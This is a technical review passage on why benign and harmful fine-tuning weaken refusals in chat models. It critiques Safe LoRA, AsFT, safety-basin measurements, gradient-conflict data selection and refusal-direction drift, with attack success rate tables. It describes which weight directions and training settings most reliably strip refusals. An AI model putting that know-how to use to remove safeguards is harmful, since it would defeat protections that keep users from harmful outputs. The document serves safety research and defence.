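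*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning that depends on how far the weights move. In its example, Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. This noise has a total length of about 260. The result is direct evidence for what the null model predicts about random updates, but it offers little protection against updates chosen by training. By a standard bound for Gaussian noise, a score of 0.9 guarantees a score of 0.5 after an arbitrary update only if the update is shorter than about 0.004. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average score over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model.

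Yang and colleagues measured the basin along the alignment difference and along a harmful direction, the update produced by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows how far they could move the weights in each direction before refusals failed.

| Model | Along the alignment difference | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
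| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and very thin in the other. The ratios are rough because neighbouring test points were about 0.01 apart for Llama and Gemma and 0.018 apart for Qwen, and the harmful widths are no larger than one such step. Still, the difference is too big for the coarse grid to explain.

The problem is that Yang and colleagues extend the result from the harmful direction to every direction orthogonal to the alignment difference. Almost any random direction is also almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment difference, and Peng and colleagues found that moving along random directions leaves refusals intact over a considerable distance. The harmful direction is dangerous because training on harmful examples produced it, not because it is orthogonal to the alignment difference.

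Moving along the alignment difference isn't always safe either. Going backwards along it by its full length turns the aligned model into the base model. Peng and colleagues followed this line for Llama 2 and found that the base model complied with far more harmful requests, and that only the aligned model had a flat safe region around it. Each width in the table is the larger of the safe distances forwards and backwards, so the safe distance backwards could be much shorter than the width listed.

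### A cosine that is hard to interpret

Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine between harmful updates and the alignment difference in Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and averaged the results over several datasets. The cosine was about 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.5 × 10⁻³ for random directions, and hardly depended on the number of examples. They conclude that harmful updates are more orthogonal to the alignment difference than random directions are, and that the alignment difference therefore encodes safety.

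Even taken at face value, these cosines correspond to angles of 89.96 and 89.5 degrees. More than 99.99% of each update's squared length is orthogonal to the alignment difference, so a penalty on the orthogonal part would be almost the same for a harmful update as for a random one.

The reported random baseline of 8.5 × 10⁻³ also looks wrong. Peng and colleagues give the expected size of the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)). For 7 billion weights, this is about 10⁻⁵, roughly 900 times smaller than the reported figure, which would fit vectors with about 8,800 entries.

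The baseline also varies suspiciously little. In a longer version of the paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a spread of about 0.3% around the average, but the absolute cosine of a single pair of random vectors should vary by about 75% of its average from one draw to the next. They may have computed cosines for many short vectors, such as the rows of weight matrices, and averaged the absolute values. Or the entries of their random vectors may not have averaged to zero, which would add the same overlap every time.

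The choice could reverse the conclusion. If 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ is a cosine over all the weights, the right baseline is 10⁻⁵, and harmful updates overlap with the alignment difference more than 60 times as much as chance predicts. The overlap would still be tiny, but it would be unusually large instead of unusually small.

Yang and colleagues' table also omits the benign updates that they say they derived for this analysis, listing only harmful and random ones. Benign updates seem likely to have the same cosine as harmful ones, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates had similar shares in the alignment subspace. If they do, the result is not specific to harmful updates.

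### Safe LoRA and the projection formula

AsFT takes its projection from an earlier defence by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. They fine-tune a model with LoRA as usual and repair it afterwards, without further data or training. For each weight matrix, let V be the alignment difference and ΔW the update. They compute a projected update CΔW and compare its direction with that of ΔW. If the cosine between the two falls below a threshold, they replace ΔW with CΔW. The exact projection is

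C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The formula projects the update onto the span of V's columns. If V had only one column, the projection would keep the part of the update that lies along it. But the matrices that Hsu and colleagues fine-tune in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If a V of that size has an inverse, its columns span the whole space, C is the identity matrix, and the projection leaves the update unchanged.

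In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a formula that is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a projection. It multiplies the update's component along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the strength of that direction in V. Doubling V doubles all these factors, whereas a real projection depends only on directions.

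A small example shows how much the interpretation of the formula matters. Let V be the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.4, and consider two diagonal updates of equal length. The first has entries 0.4 and −0.3 and is orthogonal to V. The second is −V, so it turns the aligned model back into the base model. For each update, the table shows the squared length of (I − C)ΔW, the part that AsFT penalises, as a share of the update's squared length.

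| Reading of the formula | Update orthogonal to V | Update that undoes alignment |
|---|---|---|
| V as one long vector | 100% | 0% |
| V as a matrix, exact formula | 0% | 0% |
| V as a matrix, fast formula | 60% | 54% |

Only the first reading matches the description of AsFT as a penalty on movement orthogonal to the alignment direction. Under that reading, an update could undo alignment completely without any penalty. The fast formula penalises both updates because it penalises nearly all movement.

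For real models, the fast formula probably shrinks the whole update drastically. Yang and colleagues report that the alignment difference in Llama-2-7B has an average effective rank of about 700, defined as the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with this effective rank, the formula multiplies every direction by at most 0.0084 times ‖V‖. It could keep even one direction at full strength only if ‖V‖ were at least about 120, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.03 per weight. That is about as large as the weights themselves, and alignment training presumably changes them much less.

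The Safe LoRA results fit this account. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then applied the fast formula to every updated matrix. MT-Bench is a general test of answer quality, scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Harmfulness score | Attack success rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 |
| After LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
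| After Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03% | 6.34 |

The repaired model is almost indistinguishable from the model before fine-tuning, as it would be if the formula had erased nearly all of the update. (The exact formula gave a harmfulness score of 1.18. An identity matrix would have left it at 4.66, so the computed matrix can't have been the identity. Numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix is one possible reason.)

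Hsu and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA when it changes only some of the matrices. They trained the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and the threshold selected about 11% of the updated matrices. Repairing these cut the attack success rate from 45% to 9%. The summaries' word overlap with reference summaries, which was 34% before fine-tuning, fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. The damage to refusals therefore seems to be concentrated in certain matrices, which the similarity test seems to find. Deleting the updates to the same matrices and comparing the results would show whether the projection itself contributes anything.

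Safe LoRA also helped after benign fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca raised the harmfulness score to 2.25, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 1.09. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.06 to 5.62.

### What the AsFT penalty does

AsFT acts during training. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

The penalty's strength, λ, is normally 1. In the main test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were news articles to sort by topic and 10% were harmful. A separate model classified 17.6% of the answers to unseen harmful requests as unsafe after plain fine-tuning, 5.6% with Safe LoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3%, 81.2% and 84.3%, respectively.

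In the longer version, Yang and colleagues repeat the test with other data, including some with no harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Training data | Plain | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, no harmful examples | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| News, 10% harmful | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| School maths, no harmful examples | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths, 10% harmful | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% |
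| Everyday instructions, no harmful examples | 5.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Everyday instructions, 10% harmful | 20.4% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test used 250 requests. The gap between 4.0% and 5.6% would then be four answers, too few to tell whether AsFT or Safe LoRA is better on the news task. AsFT's advantage on maths is much larger. AsFT also reduced harmful answers in three other models (from 73.6% to 15.2% in Llama-3-8B) and under full fine-tuning, so there is little doubt that it works.

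The penalty may depend little on the alignment difference. Yang and colleagues use the fast formula. If its factors are close to zero, then I − C is close to the identity and the penalty is close to λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. Treating V as a single direction gives nearly the same penalty, because the orthogonal part makes up more than 99.99% of the update. For a square matrix with an inverse, the exact matrix formula would give no penalty at all.

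The results at different penalty strengths look like the effect of a size limit. They also come from the longer version, with 10% harmful data.

| λ | Harmful answers, news | Accuracy, news | Harmful answers, maths | Accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 84.3% | 56% | 26.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 83.9% | 13.5% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 84.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 81.9% | 1.2% | 18.6% |
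| 100 | 0.8% | 74.5% | 0.4% | 15.6% |

As the penalty grows, the model gives fewer harmful answers and eventually learns less of the new task. This is what would happen if the penalty held the weights close to their starting point. (The maths results are inconsistent. At λ = 1 the share of harmful answers is 3.2% here and 14.4% in the earlier table, apparently for the same setup. The maths accuracies also seem to have been swapped, since the main results give 23.8% for plain fine-tuning and 26.0% for AsFT.)

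Yang and colleagues offer an ablation as evidence that direction matters. When they penalised only the part of the update along the alignment difference, harmful answers stayed common at every λ. But that part is so small that penalising it hardly restricts the update, so we would expect the same result if AsFT works by limiting the update's size. A better control would replace V with a random matrix that has the same singular values, or penalise ‖ΔW‖². If either worked as well as AsFT, the alignment difference would be unnecessary.

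A variant of AsFT, meant for cases where the base model is unavailable, provides better evidence that direction matters. Yang and colleagues first train on harmful data to find harmful directions, then steer fine-tuning towards directions orthogonal to them. In the main test, this lowered harmful answers from 17.6% to 9.6%, with an accuracy of 84.0%. If the variant restricts movement only along a few harmful directions, it leaves most of the update free, so a limit on the update's size can't easily explain the improvement. However, the variant was less effective than the original method, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much either method shortens the update.

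Limiting how far the weights move may be enough for a developer with mostly clean data, but it is a weaker defence against someone who wants to remove refusals. *Safety Anchor*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that large models are redundant enough that harmful training can bypass restrictions on the weights through other pathways.

### Two meanings of "safety direction"

Safe LoRA and AsFT keep the part of an update that lies along their safety direction, while null-space methods and some other defences remove the part that lies along theirs. This apparent contradiction arises because the two groups define the direction differently. Safe LoRA and AsFT use the alignment difference, which is the change that alignment training made to the weights. The other group uses safety-critical directions, along which refusals are sensitive to changes in the current weights.

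In the earlier two-weight example, where the safety loss is 50y², suppose alignment training had moved the model from (−2, 0) to (0, 0). The alignment difference would point along x and the safety-critical direction along y. An update along y would weaken refusals even though it is orthogonal to the alignment difference. With only two weights, keeping only the x component of an update is the same as removing its y component.

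The two rules have very different effects in a model with billions of weights. Keeping only the part of an update along one direction removes almost all of it, so refusals survive because the model barely changes. This rule is safe but restrictive, and its advocates have to explain how the model still learns. Removing the part along a thousand sensitive directions leaves almost all of the update in place. That gives the model plenty of room to learn, but refusals survive only if the directions that affect them were correctly identified.

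Keeping a larger subspace of the alignment difference would leave more room to learn, but it would no longer be clearly safe. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading alignment directions carried more of the harm than random ones. This is compatible with the wide basin Yang and colleagues found along the alignment difference, because the whole difference is only one direction within that subspace, and other directions may be far more sensitive.

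## Fine-tuning on the examples that conflict least with safety

Some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others. One explanation is that their gradients point the same way as those of harmful examples. If so, training on the examples that conflict least with safety should leave refusals intact. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with more than half of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on 100 low-conflict examples. This is a good reason not to rely on such screening, but it is weaker evidence about orthogonality, because Guo and colleagues did not check whether the chosen examples were orthogonal to safety-critical directions, and their training was harsh enough to damage the model's general knowledge as well.

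### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started from a first-order calculation. A training step on an example with gradient g₁ lowers the loss on another example, with gradient g₂, by about η(g₁ · g₂), where η is the learning rate. If the second example is a harmful request with a compliant answer, the step makes that answer more likely when the inner product is positive.

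They ranked harmless examples in two ways. One used only similarity to harmful answers, and the other subtracted similarity to refusals of the same requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from either end of each ranking. The table gives the share of 520 AdvBench requests that received an answer with the worst harmfulness rating, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and ranking | Most similar 100 | Least similar 100 | Random 100 |
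|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |
| Dolly, harmful answers minus refusals | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

The ranking failed when it used harmful answers alone, and on Dolly it was reversed. This is probably because compliance depends on how probable the harmful answer is relative to a refusal. Suppose a training step lowers the log-probability of a harmful answer by 0.1 and that of the refusal by 0.5. The model is now more likely to comply, even though the harmful answer has become less probable. Harmful answers and refusals have a lot in common, so many steps will raise or lower the probability of both. Subtracting the similarity to refusals removes this common part.

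He et al. also report that random Alpaca examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with the harmful gradient. Five random samples gave nearly the same value, so the overlap was systematic. A negative cosine implies that the first training step makes harmful answers less likely, yet training on random examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%. The score in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* is also a difference between two quantities, movement along danger directions and movement along safety directions.

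*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for outliers instead. It scores each example by the size of its own gradient, adjusted for the length of the answer. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave a harmfulness score of 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 3.55.

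This score is computed without any harmful answers or refusals. A large gradient means that an example would change the weights a lot, but that change wouldn't necessarily make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The lowest-ranked examples are therefore the least unusual, and not necessarily those that conflict least with safety.

### Low-conflict examples still weaken refusals

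Guo and colleagues used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the standard model and two with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They fully fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, then had GPT-4o mini judge its answers to the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Before | Random 100 | Least similar to a harmful gradient | Lowest outlier score |
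|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra safety training, 10,000 examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Picking the examples whose gradients were least similar to a harmful gradient lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 29 percentage points, but left it above 50%. In their introduction, Guo and colleagues describe the damage from low-conflict and random examples as comparable and rule out gradient conflict as the primary cause. Later, they claim only that conflict affects how severe the damage is, which fits the results better. They attribute the remaining damage to generic drift, which could include a return towards the model's behaviour before safety training. They give no figures for the most conflicting examples.

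In the model with the most safety training, the examples with the lowest outlier scores did more damage than random ones. This reversal may not be real, because the 7-point gap is about twice the standard error from sampling 330 requests. Training noise is also a few points, since the paper elsewhere reports 59.6% instead of 63.4% for what seems to be the same random-data experiment.

The collapse does not seem to depend on how the model learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues also aligned a Llama-3.1 model with direct preference optimization, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

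### Why "least similar" does not mean orthogonal

Examples are ranked by their cosine with the harmful gradient, from most positive to most negative. Those that oppose the gradient most are therefore at the bottom, below any orthogonal ones. The ranking selects an example with a cosine of −0.1 as less conflicting than one with a cosine of 0, although only the second is orthogonal. The quadratic formula for the safety loss does not depend on the cosine's sign.

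The harmful gradient is also a single direction, so an example can be orthogonal to it and still overlap with other directions that matter for refusals. Even an example that overlaps with none of them at the start may do so later, because curvature can change the direction of training.

The first ranking, as Guo and colleagues describe it, uses only similarity to harmful answers, which He and colleagues had already found unreliable. They got 53.1% from the bottom of that ranking on Llama 2, very close to the 53–55% on Llama 3.1. The version that also takes refusals into account did much better on Alpaca. Guo and colleagues did not test that version, so their results show that two particular rankings fail to protect refusals, but not that refusals collapse when conflict with safety is absent.

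An update can also resemble harmful ones without weakening refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, as a control for a different experiment, and compared the weight changes in one type of attention matrix with those from two harmful datasets. The cosines were 0.11 and 0.29, while the two harmful updates had a cosine of 0.26 with each other. Chance would give well under 0.01 for this many weights. In a similar run on ordinary Alpaca examples, the harmfulness score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after it. Similarity to harmful updates therefore predicts refusals poorly, at least without accounting for how far the weights moved.

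### Does the damage lie in the last layers?

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

Their first evidence is the curvature of the refusal log-probability, which they estimated for each weight matrix from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the standard model, the sharpest direction held 0.491 of the curvature measured over the top 64 directions in each matrix, compared with 0.271 for science questions with correct answers. This supports the premise that safety depends on few directions, but part of the difference may come from the wording of the refusals, since GPT-4o wrote them and refusals tend to sound alike. If all 100 had the same gradient, a single direction would hold all the curvature, whatever the subject. Harmless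 questions with equally uniform answers would make a fairer comparison.

The second piece of evidence is the change in curvature after fine-tuning on 100 examples. In the last layer's output projection, the sharpest curvature rose to 11.2 times its original value for refusals, but only to about 1.2 times for science questions. (This projection is the matrix that writes the feed-forward results back into the model's main stream of activations.) In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals fell.

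Guo and colleagues treat the rise in curvature as part of the cause, but it could instead result from refusals becoming less likely. They estimate curvature from the gradients of fixed refusals, and those gradients grow as the refusals become less likely. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the gradient of log p with respect to the score for refusing is 1 − p, so the estimated curvature is proportional to (1 − p)². If p falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the estimate rises about elevenfold. This would not explain why curvature rose only in the late layers, so the location of the rise is still informative.

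The same effect may explain why the extra safety training reduced the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 59.6% in the model with 10,000 safety examples and 75.4% in the standard one. This is a much smaller difference than the quadratic formula implies, since a given update should do about a hundredth of the damage when the curvature is a hundred times lower. Either the curvature estimate is a poor measure of robustness or the updates were too large for the formula.

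For the third piece of evidence, Guo and colleagues ran the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmful requests, replacing the fine-tuned model's activation after one layer with the safety-trained model's. They measured the refusal margin, which is the score of the highest-scoring refusing first token minus that of the highest-scoring complying one. Replacing the activation after the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin.

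That figure doesn't show where the damage is. The activation after the last layer contains the results of every earlier layer, and the model needs only a normalisation step and one more matrix to turn it into a choice of token. Copying that activation is therefore close to copying the answer, and would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage was. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less, which suggests that later layers contribute to the damage. To measure the last layer's contribution, one could restore its original weights and leave the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged.

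### Ten examples are enough for a repair

The damage was easy to reverse, wherever it was located. Training on 10 safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, and training on 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also made the model begin each answer with a fixed apology, without further training. This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000.

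They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm largely intact. This agrees with what Bach and colleagues inferred from the loss landscape. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that a linear classifier can still detect harmfulness from the model's activations.

The apology test is weaker evidence than the repair. In ordinary text, an apology at the start of an answer usually introduces a refusal, so a model that could not recognise harm might still go on to refuse. Ten examples of refusing might also teach a general habit of refusing. Scores on general tests mostly held up after the 50-example repair, though accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell by 10.6 points in one Llama model. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, which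 would help show whether the models recognised harm or had learned to refuse in general.

### How large were the updates?

The low-conflict experiments used full fine-tuning, which damaged the models in other ways. The next table shows results for the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Alpaca. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU |
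|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed almost a third of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU. It is hard to call that a small update, or to call the loss of general ability mild, as Guo and colleagues do. With 5,000 examples, the model did little better than guessing. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct support their description better, since its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

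Attack success rates can also be unreliable for badly damaged models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Guo and colleagues used a different judge, which may make the same mistake.

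The updates had large effects but were not especially long. Training on 100 examples for five passes with a batch size of 20 takes 25 steps. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an optimiser such as Adam would move each weight by at most about 0.00125, which gives a total length of at most about 110 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the basin experiment described earlier, the same model stayed mostly safe under random noise with a length of about 260. Size alone therefore cannot explain the lost refusals, and the direction of the update must matter, even when the training examples are ranked as low in conflict.

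LoRA on 100 examples left both refusals and MMLU almost unchanged, perhaps because 20 steps of LoRA barely changed the model. With 5,000 examples, the attack success rate rose to 44.8% while MMLU fell by only 3.3 points. This is much better evidence than the full fine-tuning results that refusals are unusually fragile. But the larger run also took nearly 800 steps instead of 20, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Running 800 steps on the same 100 examples would help separate the two.

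More training does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to train four models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each pass through the data. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then declined. After five passes, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start.

Other results with LoRA vary just as much:

- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 82% to 95%.
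- Wang and colleagues found a harmfulness score of only 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 300 steps on ordinary Alpaca data. On the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected, it was 1.59.
- *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on school mathematics.
- Guo and colleagues' own models with extra safety training were less well protected than the standard one. After LoRA on 100 examples, their attack success rates were 24.5% and 11.0%.

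LoRA's partial protection may come from changing the weights in fewer directions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes in most layers, and conjectured that many of these changes are unnecessary and interfere with other abilities. The paper is about safety training that harms reasoning, so applying its conjecture to refusals is an extrapolation.

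### How much do the training settings explain?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation settings cause much of the damage that researchers attribute to harmless data. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes. The best settings lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the answer-quality score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. Using a running average of the weights lowered the attack success rate further, to 2.7%, with a quality score of 4.33. LoRA gave an attack success rate of 3.7%.

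They attribute this to how far the weights move. Across their models, attack success tended to rise with the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to each weight removed refusals while general ability declined slowly, as the basin account predicts.

Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. First, a direct penalty on large weight changes lowered the attack success rate only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and left it at 18.5% on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak, since Kim and colleagues do not report its strength, but the result also casts some doubt on the idea that AsFT works just by keeping updates small. Second, with the running-average setting that gave 2.7%, the printed formula reduces the share of the original weights to less than a millionth within ten steps. If the formula is right, the average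 cannot work by holding the model near its starting point.

Kim and colleagues' account probably explains much of what Guo and colleagues observed. Guo and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on low-conflict examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 times Kim and colleagues' default. Kim and colleagues report that at this rate the model goes wrong early and extra passes over the data do not help. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness levelled off at a high value at rates above this, and suggest a lower rate as a simple mitigation. Guo and colleagues give no results for full fine-tuning at lower rates. A developer who monitored general ability would probably have rejected the damaged Llama models before testing their refusals.

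Better settings reduce the problem but do not remove it. On Dolly, the best settings lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi-3 model. Guo and colleagues' 5,000-example LoRA run is also hard to dismiss as careless training, because it preserved most of the model's general knowledge.

The choice of dataset also matters. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, and measured an attack success rate of 0.0%. Training on a similar number of Dolly examples gave a rate of 16.0%. ORCA was slightly more similar than Dolly to a set of safety examples, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the difference. They do not report how far each dataset moved the weights, so the ORCA update may have been smaller or pointed in a less harmful direction.

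## Drift in activations back toward earlier behaviour

Most experiments so far measure interference by inner products between weight changes or gradients. But whether a model refuses a particular request depends on the activations its weights produce for that request, and two orthogonal weight changes can push those activations in opposite directions.

### Orthogonal matrices that cancel

Consider a single layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first input is 1 if a request is harmful, and the second is 1 for any request at all. A harmful request is therefore x = (1, 1) and a harmless one is (0, 1). The refusal direction is r = (1, 0), so the first output is the refusal signal. Safety training gave the layer the matrix S, and fine-tuning on a new task adds D (each inner bracket is a row):

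S = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and D = [[0, −1], [0, 0]]

The two matrices have their non-zero entries in different positions, so their inner product is zero. Before fine-tuning, the harmful request gives Sx = (1, 0), a refusal signal of 1. The update adds Dx = (−1, 0), which reduces the signal to 0. The matrices are orthogonal because they act on different inputs, but they affect the same output, and a harmful request contains both inputs.

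The change in the signal is rᵀDx, which equals the inner product of D with the matrix rxᵀ = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. Half of D's squared length lies along that matrix, so the update is far from orthogonal to the safety-critical direction, although it is orthogonal to what safety training added. In a deep network, checking only this layer would not be enough, because an update to an earlier layer could change x to (0, 1) and remove the signal without changing S.

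The update also lowers the harmless request's signal from 0 to −1, so the gap between the two requests is still 1. If the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 0.5, it now answers both requests, even though its activations separate them as well as before. This would explain how harmfulness can still be detected from the activations of models that have stopped refusing.

In real models, the second input might correspond to something like "this is an open request that calls for a direct answer". *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* gives some support for this. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which consists of such requests, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Task-specific datasets mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception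 was school mathematics in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, so the type of data does not reliably predict how much refusals will weaken.

### The refusal direction

The single refusal direction in the example comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that controlled refusals. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

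Later work found more than one direction for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusals. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction does not account for refusals in Qwen3 8B and 14B, although random directions had no effect in those models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with a shared core. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal.

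A developer who monitors one direction could miss damage along others, and the monitored direction may itself move. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that the refusal direction drifts during instruction fine-tuning, and that limiting the drift reduces the loss of refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and the position in the text where researchers find the direction. These results are evidence against the premise that safety directions stay fixed, at least in activations.

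### Drift toward the base model

Fine-tuning may move a model's activations back toward those it had before alignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and a version of the aligned model that developed emergent misalignment after further training on insecure code. Giordani argues that this further training erodes alignment rather than teaching new behaviour.

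For each layer, Giordani averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answers in the insecure-code data, then subtracted the base model's average from the aligned model's to get an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the further-trained model stayed close to the aligned model in early layers and moved toward the base model in deeper ones.

This fits the erosion account, but Giordani measured the drift on the kind of text that the third model had trained on, so some of the drift may reflect familiarity with insecure code. The alignment direction also includes everything else that alignment changed, such as tone and answer format. A model trained on secure code, which does not become broadly misaligned, would have been a useful control.

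Giordani also compared gradients from two datasets whose answers contained identical insecure code. In one, the user's request explained that the code was for teaching. Gradients from the two datasets were often orthogonal or opposed, so changing the request alone can change the direction of training. However, Giordani centred the gradients before comparing them. If that meant subtracting the average over both datasets, and the datasets were the same size, their average gradients would be exactly opposite whatever the data, so the opposition may be partly an artefact.

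### The reversion direction

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, studied drift after fine-tuning on harmless data. They propose that the long early phases of training create dominant patterns of behaviour, that later alignment moves the model only a short distance from them, and that further fine-tuning tends to move it back toward them. They test this with a "reversion direction" in activation space, defined from the model's training history. This direction points toward a stand-in for the earlier behaviour, since they do not claim to observe the dominant pattern itself.

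In the main experiments, the cosine between the activation drift and the reversion direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. The share of the drift's squared length along the reversion direction, which is the square of the cosine, therefore rose from 18% to 42%. At step 100 the cosine was 0.648, so the drift's direction had apparently settled early, although its size may have kept growing.

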